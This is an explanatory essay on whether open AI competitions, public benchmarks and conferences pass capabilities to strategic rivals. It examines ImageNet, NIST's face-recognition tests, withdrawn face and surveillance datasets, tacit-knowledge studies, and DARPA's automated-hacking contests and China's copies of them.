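# Do open AI competitions and public benchmarks transfer capabilities to strategic rivals?

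## What a contest, a benchmark or a conference can pass on to a rival

AI researchers measure their progress largely in public. They post test questions and scoring programs for anyone to download, run contests that foreigners may enter, and present their methods at international conferences. Many participants work in countries that policymakers call strategic rivals, meaning countries that treat each other as military or technological competitors. The United States and China are the main example.

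People disagree about whether open AI contests, benchmarks and conferences are wise, because the openness that lets outsiders check a claim also lets rivals learn from it. Those who want tighter limits point out that a foreign laboratory can download a benchmark, train on it and read the winning entry's code. Defenders of openness answer that the same know-how spreads through papers anyway, that foreign entrants contribute ideas as well as take them, and that a test is poor if outsiders can't inspect it. Either side could be right in a particular case. Relevant cases include the ImageNet image contest, American face-recognition tests, automated-hacking contests in the United States and China, China's withdrawal from the hacking contest Pwn2Own, a public speed contest that contributed to the Chinese model Kimi K2, coding and safety benchmarks, and attempts since 1980 to keep some researchers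 out of conferences.

Transfer here means that a rival gained a capability, or gained it sooner, because of something it got through a contest, a benchmark or a conference. Most of the difficulty is in judging whether the rival gained it sooner, since a capable rival would often have developed it eventually.

### How the public tests work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) gathered 3,765 benchmarks from computer vision and language processing alone. They argued that benchmarks "steer" progress as well as measure it, because a new best score on an established benchmark brings wide recognition, which attracts effort. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by score. An open competition is a contest that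 outsiders, usually including foreigners, may enter under published rules.

Most of these share a design that the US military helped to make standard. In the 1980s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, was paying for work on speech recognition, and participants at a meeting in autumn 1986 discussed a common set of tests. Pallett, of the government's measurement agency, the National Bureau of Standards, set out how to run them in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*. They used selected recordings from a speech database and "live talkers", people who spoke to the machine. DARPA's later speech and language programmes followed this pattern, which researchers now call the common-task method.

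The statistician David Donoho reduced the method to three parts, as *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) recounts: public training data, enrolled competitors who all try to learn a prediction rule from those data, and a referee who scores the rules they submit. Some twenty years after DARPA's speech tests, Netflix used the same method when it offered $1 million for the best prediction of its customers' choices. Most organisers now leave the scoring to a specialist website such as Kaggle, and about three quarters use such a platform, according to *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023), a handbook for people who run contests.

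Contests usually score entries on a held-out test set, meaning questions or data that the organiser keeps secret. Without one, a team can tune its system to the answers. Even with one, a team that submits often enough can work out what scores well on the hidden test. *Data-Centric Governance* (2023) describes a research team that did this through several sham accounts and was then banned. Organisers keep the test secret so that scores are reliable, but this also limits what a rival can learn. Someone who submits to a hidden test gets back little more than a number, while someone who downloads a whole benchmark has the questions, the answers and the scoring program.

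### Four things that can pass

The easiest transfers to trace are data, code and trained models. Kaggle alone offers more than 500,000 public datasets and 400,000 code notebooks, including winning solutions. *MLE-Dojo* (2025) shows how extensively others can reuse such material. It started with about 600 Kaggle competitions and turned 200 of them into practice tasks for AI agents that do machine-learning engineering. Most of the contests had never released the answers to their test questions, but this did not prevent reuse, because the project split the public training data into new training and test sets.

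Methods can spread without any of the original materials. Google's researchers published the Transformer, the network design underneath today's language models, in 2017. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) found that the makers of the ten largest publicly documented language models of mid-2023 had adopted Google's innovations, including the Transformer, more often than any other company's. The Transformer paper appeared at a leading conference, but the researchers had posted it online about six months earlier, so it is unclear how much the conference added to the transfer.

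Third, a rival can learn that something is possible and gain a target to aim at. After the Second World War, for example, many in France thought an atomic bomb too ambitious for any country but a superpower. Britain's test in October 1952 undermined that belief, and in 1954 the French government committed itself to building a bomb, although the British test had taught French physicists nothing about how to do so. A high leaderboard score also shows rivals what is possible, and it gives them an exact figure to beat.

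People who work together also pass on skills and contacts. Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024) wrote a chapter in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* on how to build contest datasets. Their group included researchers from two American national laboratories, Argonne and Oak Ridge, as well as from Google and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The author list proves that they were in contact, but not that anyone learned something they couldn't have read in the finished chapter.

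### What readers cannot get from documents

How much the contact matters depends on the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, which sociologists of science have worked on for fifty years. People can write down and copy explicit knowledge, such as papers, code, data and recipes. They learn tacit knowledge through practice and contact, and documents don't fully convey it. For example, most adults can ride a bicycle, but hardly any could write instructions that would teach a child to do it.

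Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory got the first one running in early 1968 and kept it secret for two years before announcing it. The device was neither large nor expensive, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. Several people had tried to build one from written sources alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had managed it. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Four of the twelve links that carried the skill involved a person moving for a longer stay.

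One source laboratory shared the equations for its laser's curved electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one group of recipients found impossible. Another British team filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American team used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The people who knew how to build the laser didn't know which of its features mattered, so they couldn't have written the right instructions even if they had wanted to, and some didn't want to. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for a reader to repeat it. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser, and they failed. If that holds more widely, a conference delegate who only listened to a talk is unlikely to pass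 on much skill.

Collins conceded that the case suited the argument unusually well, because the field was new and much of the skill lay in visible hardware. A harder test is a technology that governments have gone to great lengths to copy. A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, written with Graham Spinardi, examines nuclear weapons, using interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories and the histories of national bomb programmes. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the first American plutonium bomb. With those papers and Stalin's full backing, the Soviet team needed four years to build its copy, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain took five years, even with more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. Its high-explosive castings shrank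 unevenly, and its engineers ended up filling the gaps with adhesive tape. Iraq later bought furnaces, presses and relevant computer programs abroad, but still had no weapon in 1991.

Those durations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. They also found that most countries that went on from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb did so faster than the United States, so tacit knowledge may matter most for a country's first atomic bomb.

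Documents can, however, be enough to design a weapon. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California picked three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons, gave them only unclassified sources and asked for a credible bomb design. They produced one, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. Turning a design into a working device seems to take most of the time. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan detailed plans of a bomb that China had already exploded, and Pakistan still took several years to master the implosion system. The significance of tacit knowledge is open to debate even in ordinary laboratory science. Nature's 2014 editorial *A little knowledge* called it "moot".

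### What changes when the know-how is code

AI know-how is more explicit than know-how about lasers or bombs, because so much of it runs on a computer. A training script, unlike an article about a laser, carries out the procedure it describes, so anyone who downloads it and has suitable data and machines can repeat the training without asking which details matter. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, listed such "turnkey" packaging among the ways in which a difficult experiment becomes routine and no longer requires personal contact. For AI, then, materials and methods probably matter more than visits, and a ban on attending a conference would do little to stop the transfer if the code is online.

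The bomb designers had code too, though. Modern American weapons-design programs had between 100,000 and a million lines, yet the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said that a newcomer with a good physics background took five years to become useful. Designers had to judge when a program was wrong, largely because the programs only approximated an explosion and there were few full tests.

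Small AI experiments cost little to repeat, so a rival's engineers can build up judgement by themselves. Few people, however, get to practise on the largest training runs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that Google's largest publicly announced run grew about ten-million-fold over eleven years. Published code probably passes on nearly all of a small technique but much less of what it takes to train a leading model. The rival also needs the computers, which benchmarks don't supply.

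### The test for each case

Showing that a rival attended an event and later did well isn't enough to establish transfer. Four questions do most of the work, and they apply in the same form whether the learner is Chinese or American:

- Is there a dated chain from the event to the rival's system, such as a download, a citation, reused code or a visit?
- How much later would the rival have got there otherwise?
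- Did the gain matter strategically, for instance to military power, to espionage or to the race to build leading models?
- What flowed back to the side that opened its doors?

The Soviet bomb is a well-documented case of transfer. Documents on the American design reached the Soviet designers in the second half of 1945, and they exploded a copy in 1949. Nobody doubts that the stakes were high, and no knowledge came back in exchange. How much time the transfer saved is much harder to judge. The Soviet designers already had a bomb design of their own under way and switched to the American one because it was safer. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, said that Fuchs's information hardly reduced the number of experiments they had to do. Together with the official American history of the project, it did give them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

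In the sapphire study, know-how passed from East to West. For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, rang far longer than any Western laboratory could measure. They put the crystals' quality factor, a measure of how slowly the vibration dies away, at 400 million. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried to match this, but nobody outside Russia had got past about 50 million. In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian colleague then worked with them in Glasgow. After that colleague's second visit, in June 1999, they measured more than 100 million. These events can be dated almost to the day, and the years of failure elsewhere suggest that the visits saved considerable time, although Collins blamed missing tacit knowledge for only part of the delay. The strategic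 stakes were modest. The Western groups wanted sapphire for mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors, while the early Russian work had served the guidance of cruise missiles. The Russians gained mainly credibility, since some Western scientists had doubted their results.

A contest win is not enough to answer any of the four questions. It shows what the team could do when it submitted its entry, and the team may have had all of that ability before the contest. If anyone learned from the contest, it is more likely to have been the losing teams that later read the winner's code. So when a Chinese team wins an American contest, know-how may flow to the United States. To show that it flowed to China, one would need evidence from before the win, for example that the team had trained on the organiser's data or had improved faster after an earlier round than similar teams that did not take part.

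A high score can also overstate a system's capability. Facebook ran a $1 million contest for software that detects faked videos, and *Data-Centric Governance* reports that every model did significantly worse on videos from the platform's users than on those Facebook had produced. Equal scores are also poor evidence of transfer between countries. Ott and colleagues found that results on a large share of benchmarks quickly came close to the maximum score, where American and Chinese systems will tie whether or not either side learned from the other.

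## ImageNet and the face-recognition tests: Chinese firms in American evaluations

In the 2010s Chinese computer-vision teams made heavy use of American tests and datasets, and what they could gain from each depended on how it worked. The ImageNet challenge offered a large training set and encouraged entrants to publish their methods. Companies submitted software to the US government's face-recognition test and received a score. MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, two collections of images of people, were free to download without entering a contest. SenseTime and Hikvision, two Chinese suppliers of surveillance technology, both entered ImageNet and ran experiments on DukeMTMC.

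### What ImageNet gave its entrants

ImageNet is a database of photographs that researchers at American universities gathered from Flickr and search engines and labelled by hand. From 2010 to 2017 they ran a yearly contest on part of it. Under the rules of ImageNet (2015), registered teams could download 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, a set unchanged since 2012. The organisers also released 50,000 labelled images for checking progress and 100,000 test images with the labels withheld.

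For each test image, a program could name five categories, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong. They allowed five guesses because a photograph often shows several objects while the official label names only one. By "ImageNet score", most people mean the percentage of images with an error.

In the localisation task the program also had to draw a box around the object. Let cᵢ and bᵢ be the program's i-th label and box, C the correct label, and Bₘ the boxes that people had drawn around objects of that category. Let d be 0 if the label is right and 1 if it is wrong, and let f be 0 if the two boxes overlap by more than 50% and 1 otherwise. The error for the image is then

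min over i and m of max{ d(cᵢ, C), f(bᵢ, Bₘ) }

which comes to 0 only if at least one guess has both the right label and a good enough box. A separate detection task covered 200 categories, and the team that was most accurate in the largest number of categories won.

In 2015 Nvidia and IBM offered any team accepted into the ImageNet competition up to 30 days' free use of graphics processors, the chips on which researchers train neural networks. Benchmarks don't normally provide computing power. The organisers wanted teams to share their methods in return. A team could submit a "closed" entry with only an abstract, or an "open" entry, which required it to reveal most details but gave it more time to present at the workshop. The organisers also used Datatang, a Chinese data company, to draw the boxes around objects for the new video task.

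This contest also produced the best-known case of a team using extra accounts to probe a hidden test. In June 2015 the ImageNet organisers announced that a team from Baidu, the Chinese search company, had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months. The limit was two submissions a week, which would have allowed about 48. The organisers asked Baidu to stay out for 12 months, and the team apologised for what it called a mistake. Baidu mostly learned which model variants did well on these particular images, which was of little use outside the contest but undermined the comparison with other teams.

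### Who won from 2015 to 2017

The official results for ImageNet 2015, ImageNet 2016 and ImageNet 2017 give these winners among teams that used only the contest's own data:

| Year | Classification error | Localisation error | Detection categories won, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.57%, Microsoft Research Asia | 9.02%, Microsoft Research Asia | 194, Microsoft Research Asia |
| 2016 | 2.99%, Trimps-Soushen | 7.71%, Trimps-Soushen | 109, CUImage |
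| 2017 | 2.25%, WMW | 6.23%, NUS-Qihoo | 85, BDAT |

Microsoft Research Asia is Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. CUImage was from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and SenseTime. WMW had two members from Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company, and one from the University of Oxford. NUS-Qihoo was from the National University of Singapore and the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, and BDAT was from a university in Nanjing and Imperial College London. Every winner in these three years included people at a Chinese or Hong Kong institution or at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, and Microsoft was the only American organisation among them. The classification error was 28% in 2010, according to the organisers' overview, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017).

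Both the 2016 team list and the overview by Park and colleagues give Trimps-Soushen's affiliation as the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the ministry that runs China's police. A Chinese police laboratory therefore won two of the main tasks of the best-known American image contest in 2016 and came second in both the following year.

This is the strongest case in ImageNet for transfer to a rival state, and the order of events supports it. The police laboratory appeared in the 2014 results, well behind the leaders in detection. In 2015 it came second in localisation, with an error of 12.3% against Microsoft's 9.0%. Microsoft's researchers then published their method, and the laboratory used it in its 2016 entry along with several of Google's networks, according to its own description. It combined the predictions of these networks, giving more weight to the more accurate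 ones, and its localisation error fell to 7.7%. In classification it beat a team from Facebook and the University of California, San Diego, by 0.04 percentage points, or 40 images out of 100,000.

It is much less clear whether the contest itself made the difference. The methods were in public papers, and their inventors had released trained networks that anyone could download. One master's student in Hyderabad built an entry for the same contest on these networks, and the police laboratory could have built on them without entering. The contest gave the laboratory labelled data, a yearly deadline and some prestige, and in return the team had to describe what it did. The team also spoke at the 2015 workshop, and ImageNet put the slides and videos online. Better image recognition is useful to a police ministry, but the results don't show whether any police system used the winning networks.

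### Where the winning methods went

In December 2015, Microsoft's Beijing laboratory published a method called the residual network. Until then, adding layers to an image network beyond a certain point made it harder to train and worsened its results. Residual networks have shortcuts that carry the input of a block of layers past those layers and add it to their output. Each block then only has to learn a correction to its input, and it can pass the input on unchanged if no correction is useful. With these shortcuts, the team trained a network of 152 layers, while the previous year's ImageNet winner had 22. *Deep Residual Learning*, a slide presentation by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), lists the team's first places in all five main tracks of ImageNet and its sister contest COCO.

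This laboratory and this contest probably did not give the world residual networks much sooner. Google's team, under the name ReCeption, finished only 14 images behind Microsoft in classification with a network that had no such shortcuts. Researchers in Switzerland had published a similar design earlier in 2015, in which learned gates controlled the shortcuts. Someone would likely have found the simpler version within a year or two.

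The method spread quickly in every direction, though. Google's researchers added shortcuts to their own networks and found that the networks trained much faster. In 2016 a team from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and SenseTime started from Google's network with shortcuts, designed a new building block for it and trained more than 20 large versions, most of them with over 500 layers. The team used training software it had written from scratch, and came third in classification behind the police laboratory and Facebook.

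Facebook's entry, ResNeXt, also extended the residual network. One of its four designers was Kaiming He, the lead author of the Beijing work, who by then worked for Facebook. In Collins's study of lasers, moving a person to another laboratory was one of the surest ways to pass on a skill. Kaiming He took his experience of building the original network from Beijing to an American company.

ImageNet's 2017 entries built on the American extension in turn. The Singapore team and Qihoo 360 compared their new design with ResNeXt and reported that it did better with a network that was 26% smaller and needed 25% less computation. They promised to release the trained networks. WMW won classification with squeeze-and-excitation networks, which add a small module to existing designs. An image network produces many "channels", each of which responds to a different pattern. The module averages each channel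 over the whole image, uses these averages to compute how much each channel matters for that image, and strengthens or weakens the channels accordingly.

Chinese and American teams both adopted squeeze-and-excitation networks. A team from Baidu and Beihang University in Beijing won a 2018 contest on classifying web images with a system based on ResNeXt, squeeze-and-excitation networks and the Singapore design, according to the team descriptions in ETH Zurich's *Challenge Results*. Google's engineers later put squeeze-and-excitation modules into EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two image-recognition networks designed to use little computation.

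The United States may well have made the largest strategic gain. Google's Transformer has a residual shortcut around every one of its sub-layers, and so do today's American language models. An American company paid for the research and employed the researchers, so this isn't a clear case of China supplying a rival. But a rule barring researchers in China would have excluded the people who developed this method, the most influential to come out of the contest.

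ImageNet's data probably did more for Chinese laboratories than its contest did. A team that wanted 1.2 million labelled photographs in 2012 would otherwise have had to spend money and months collecting them, although China had enough people to do it, as the work for the video task showed. Access soon stopped depending on the contest. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) point out in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* that Keras and PyTorch, two standard toolkits for machine learning, include networks already trained on ImageNet. ImageNet's licence allows only non-commercial research and teaching, but they found nine public code repositories that offered such networks under commercial licences.

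### A face-recognition test that returns only a score

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran DARPA's speech tests in 1987 under an earlier name, now runs the leading test of face recognition. The test was long called the Face Recognition Vendor Test, but NIST has since split it into two programmes, one for recognising people and one for analysing face images. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the test is meant to help the US government and law enforcement decide where and how to use the technology. NIST's plan for the current series opened the test, free of charge, to "any organization worldwide".

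Companies wrap their software in an interface that NIST has published and send it to NIST to run, whereas ImageNet entrants downloaded the data and sent in answers. NIST gives developers a few images only to confirm that the software produces the same output at NIST as on the developer's own machines. These images aren't necessarily like the real test images and aren't suitable for training or testing. NIST then times the software, runs the full evaluation and publishes a report.

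The real images are visa photos, mugshots, webcam images, selfies, photos "in the wild" and pictures from child-exploitation cases, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). Most of these would have to stay secret for privacy reasons even if no rival existed. Since 2017 developers have been able to submit software at any time. The first tests were one-to-one, checking whether two photos show the same person, as at a passport gate. In February 2018 NIST added one-to-many tests, in which the software searches a database for a match.

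A company can learn a little from this. If its error rate is high on webcam images and low on visa photos, it knows where to work next, and it can submit again to see whether the work has helped. NIST also publishes more detailed studies, including one in 2019 that measured how accuracy varied between demographic groups for nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million images of over 8 million people. But a company that finds a weakness still has to find its own data and remedy. By the first section's test, there is hardly any chain from NIST to a better Chinese algorithm.

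The tests improved Chinese firms' reputations. Six Russian and Chinese companies held the top places in the early rankings of the one-to-one test, according to Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers*, and Chinese companies used their results in publicity. This had commercial value, since many public and private buyers expect or even require a NIST evaluation, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. Better sales may fund better research and so indirectly improve capabilities, but nobody seems to have measured this effect.

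Through NIST's tests, the United States measured how good its rivals' software was, using its own images and staff. The State Department chose the French company IDEMIA to screen passport applications, citing its accuracy in the tests compared with suppliers that were neither Russian nor Chinese. The American company Ever AI, which came seventh in a later round, advertised its position among Western competitors. Buyers who ruled out Chinese products could still use the tests to see how much accuracy they were giving up.

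In 2019 Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, drafted an "End Support of Digital Authoritarianism Act", which went to NIST for comment that May. According to the South China Morning Post's *How the US plans to crack down on Chinese facial recognition tech*, it would have barred companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries that consistently violate human rights from NIST's face-recognition test. Biometric Update's *Biometrics companies from China and Russia could be banned from NIST FRVT* noted that no Iranian or North Korean company appeared ever to have taken part, so in practice the bill was about China and Russia.

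The best argument for the bill was that a good NIST score is in effect an American government certificate, and some of the companies that could earn one were helping Chinese police track the Uyghur minority. That is a reasonable objection, but it has little to do with know-how. The bill would have done very little to stop transfer, because NIST was not handing out data or methods, and the US government would have lost its insight into Chinese software.

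No such exclusion was in force five years later. Under the rules in NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), developers around the world could again enter a test for free if they signed an agreement and submitted encrypted software. Participation in the one-to-one test has also broadened. The March 2026 update included first entries from Iris ID and Vietnam's FPT Telecom, and new software from returning developers in India and Vietnam, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The top of the ranking had barely changed since January, except that the American company ROC did well with a new algorithm.

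NIST chose to keep this test's images secret, but it gave researchers the images for its earlier Face Recognition Grand Challenge, which was meant to advance technology for the US government. It still makes those images available.

### Faces and footage that anyone could download

Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 to speed up research on recognising very large numbers of people. According to *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021), the dataset held about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people, which Microsoft had collected from the web without asking them. It came with a list of one million names, but Microsoft supplied no pictures for about 900,000 of them and left researchers to find their own.

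Researchers at a joint laboratory of SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong used the list of names alone as search terms to collect roughly 7 million more images of another 285,000 people. Megvii, another Chinese face-recognition company, and Huawei used the dataset, as did IBM, Hitachi, Canon and Microsoft itself. The Beijing company OrionStar won a contest that Microsoft ran on the dataset in 2017.

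Researchers from Microsoft's Asian laboratory and China's National University of Defense Technology, which answers to the country's Central Military Commission, used MS-Celeb-1M images in a joint paper. The paper was about working out a scene's lighting from the highlights on a face, with possible applications in three-dimensional face recognition. This collaboration is probably a greater transfer concern than downloading the dataset, because it involved direct contact between the researchers.

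On one day in March 2014, researchers at Duke University in North Carolina filmed the campus with eight cameras while students walked between classes. They recorded more than 2 million frames of around 2,000 people, and in 2016 they put the footage online as DukeMTMC, a benchmark for following people from one camera to another. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation paid for the work, as the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* reported. Recognising the same pedestrian in different cameras, called person re-identification, is useful to anyone who runs a surveillance network.

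Chinese researchers became the main users of the data. The newspaper cites a count by Harvey and Jules LaPlace, who verified 143 uses in Chinese research, or 47.8% of the world total, and 57 in American research. That puts the total at about 300 and the American share at about 19%. Hikvision, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk tested their methods on the data or on extensions of it, as did two Chinese military institutions, the National University of Defense Technology and the Army Engineering University.

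These counts are good evidence that Chinese organizations used the dataset, but weak evidence that it gave them an advantage. Harvey and LaPlace counted published papers, so they missed whatever companies did in private. On the other hand, American researchers could read the papers behind all 143 Chinese uses, which amounted to a large body of free research on an American benchmark. Chinese and American users also overlapped. *Duke MTMC Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) lists one 2018 paper twice, once under the Chinese company CloudWalk and once under IBM and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its lists also include the US Department of Homeland Security, Microsoft, and a paper with authors from both University College London and China's National University of Defense Technology.

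Without DukeMTMC, Chinese surveillance systems would probably have arrived at most a few months later. By 2015 researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing had published Market-1501, a re-identification dataset filmed on their own campus. Companies that sold cameras to the police presumably had their own footage, and SenseTime's search for 7 million extra faces shows that it could gather images on the scale of Microsoft's collection. DukeMTMC saved Chinese researchers some filming and labelling, and it let them compare their results with those of foreign groups.

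Other face datasets show the same pattern. In *Transnational Flows of Face Recognition Image Training Data*, Harvey (2021) examined 30 public collections with 24 million photos. Most of the photos came from American search engines and the American photo site Flickr, while most of the research citing the collections came from China. At least 8,428 of the photos came from embassies' Flickr accounts, most of them American. Because the photos were already on the public web, the collections saved users the work of gathering and sorting them but did not provide access to anything previously unavailable.

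### What happened after the withdrawals

In April 2019 the *Financial Times* reported on links between the Chinese military and the Microsoft and Duke datasets, and both disappeared from their official websites within weeks. Neither owner gave competition with China as the reason. Microsoft told the press that its research challenge was over. Duke took its site down on 25 April because the researchers had broken the terms of their ethics approval, which allowed filming only in a defined indoor space and sharing the data only on request. They had filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website.

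Copies of MS-Celeb-1M continued to circulate after the original was removed. By 10 June, the dataset was back on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, mainly because of the Chinese AI company Hyper.ai, and had been downloaded 44 times. That autumn, Imperial College London and the Chinese project InsightFace used cropped faces from it for a new contest with prize money from Huawei. Microsoft's own researchers used the dataset again in a November 2019 paper and put a smaller version online.

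To measure how widely the withdrawn datasets were still used, Peng and colleagues examined 946 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, an older face dataset called Labeled Faces in the Wild, or datasets and models derived from these. In a 20% sample, they found that papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, had used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. If the sample is representative, the totals for that year were about 270 and 365, and the researchers regard their counts as lower bounds. The figures cover users worldwide and don't show how many were Chinese.

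Much of the later use was of derivatives. DukeMTMC-ReID, a cropped version for re-identification that someone could make automatically from the original, was far more popular than the original. Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original Duke footage anywhere, but two derived datasets still contained its images. They found the original MS-Celeb-1M in two places, along with five derived datasets and 20 code repositories with networks already trained on it. A rival with one of these networks doesn't need the photographs. Neither owner stated officially that people should stop using the withdrawn data.

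Licences did no better. MS-Celeb-1M's terms allowed only non-commercial research, but only three of the 21 repositories with trained networks that Peng and colleagues identified passed that restriction on. DukeMTMC's licence also barred commercial use, but a military university that downloaded the footage for its research was arguably within the terms, since a government is not a commercial user. If the researchers had followed the access rule in Duke's ethics approval, anyone who wanted the footage would have had to ask for it, and the university would have known who had it. Duke's spokesman, Michael Schoenfeld, told the Chronicle in 2019 that the university had "no way of knowing" how people had used the data.

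## DARPA's contests for automated hacking and China's versions of them

NIST gives face-recognition companies little more than a score. DARPA has released far more from its two contests for cyber reasoning systems, software that finds and repairs security flaws in other software without human help. After the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, it published the attacks and repairs that the competing systems wrote. After the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023–2025, the finalists had to publish their systems. Between the two contests, China set up a series modelled on the first, and its military eventually ran some of them.

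### What the machines did in 2016

According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event*, 104 teams registered in 2014 and 28 reached the qualifying round. Seven reached the final, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 alongside the hackers' conference DEF CON. The final was a game of capture the flag, in which each side defends the programs on its own server and tries to break into its opponents' copies. Hackers normally play it by hand, but in the final the teams' computers played without human help.

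DARPA's *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament* explains that a referee gave all seven machines the same small programs, which the organisers had written with at least one flaw in each. A machine could repair its own copy, and it could capture a flag by writing an input that crashed an opponent's copy in a controlled way or read its protected memory. The referee also kept sending ordinary requests, because a machine could otherwise protect a program by shutting it down.

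For each program in each of the 96 rounds, the score was

100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured how well the program still worked. Security was 2 if no opponent had broken in and 1 if one had. Evaluation ran from 1 to 2, depending on how many opponents' copies the machine had broken into. A perfect machine would earn 400 points per program per round. A machine that left the program untouched would earn 200, or 100 once an opponent had a working attack.

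Mayhem, which the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure had built on a decade of research at Carnegie Mellon University, won the $2 million first prize with 270,042 points. fuzzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, analysed the score data that DARPA released and found that Mayhem had done nothing for about the last 30 rounds because it was taking too long to receive data. A machine that did nothing all day would have scored about 258,500 and come third, ahead of Mechanical Phish, the entry from Shellphish, a team that started at the University of California, Santa Barbara. That estimate may be slightly high, since some attacks that failed against repaired programs would have worked on unrepaired ones.

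DEF CON's organisers then invited Mayhem to play against the best human teams. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, expected it to come last (DARPA, 2016), and it did. Mayhem finished with 72,047 points, compared with 73,368 for the human team just above it and 113,555 for the winners, according to the organisers, LegitBS (2016). Mayhem had been ahead of some human teams at times during the game, and Chinese policy writers paid more attention to this than to the final ranking.

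### How China copied the contest

The main account of China's response is *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Chinese policy publications and industry magazines followed DARPA's contest from its announcement in 2014. That year Xi Jinping, China's leader, called for the country to become a "cyber powerhouse", and officials had to work out which technologies this vague goal required.

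One of those officials was Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In spring 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread through computer networks worldwide, including China's. Xu published an article that year on what China should learn from American work on automated attack and defence. It called Mayhem's performance the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity". Mayhem had briefly been ahead of two of the fourteen human teams in 2016, a few months after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The article urged China to speed up work on robots that could attack, defend and repair networks.

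The comparison with AlphaGo was technically wrong, because AlphaGo had learned from data and, as Cary notes, none of the systems in DARPA's contest or the Chinese contests used machine learning. It may still have been persuasive. China's national AI plan of 2017 called for more research on AI and cybersecurity, but its wording is too general to trace to Xu. A follow-up plan for 2018 to 2020 explicitly named the discovery of software flaws.

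China held its first Robot Hacking Game in Wuhan in September 2017, thirteen months after DARPA's final in Las Vegas. The Ministry of Education, the Cyberspace Administration and the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, supervised it. The scoring differed from DARPA's, but the machines also had to find, repair and exploit flaws. Teams even decorated their server racks with similar lights, coloured trim and logos.

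An earlier report, CyberScoop's *Huawei tried to acquire technology from the winners of the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2017), mentions a Chinese machine-against-machine contest in January 2017 that emphasized attack more than DARPA's did. A person who knew about the planning told the reporter that DARPA's contest had inspired it. If the date is right, China copied the format within five months of DARPA's contest.

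The Wuhan contest was billed as international, but only three of its 22 teams came from abroad, one each from the United States, Ukraine and Russia. Halfbit, a team from the National University of Defense Technology, won. Researchers at this military university had also used the Microsoft and Duke face datasets. Cary writes that Halfbit beat a finalist from DARPA's contest, but the evidence for this is indirect. The American team, from the University of California, Riverside, competed under a new name, and its probable leader, Chengyu Song, had been one of nine members of a finalist team in DARPA's contest.

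Someone familiar with the contest told Cary that one Chinese team had simply copied code published by a participant in DARPA's contest. The team didn't win. This account comes from a single anonymous source but is plausible. If the code was Shellphish's, the original had scored lower than an idle machine would have. A copied system also needs people who know how to adapt it to new rules and fix it when it fails.

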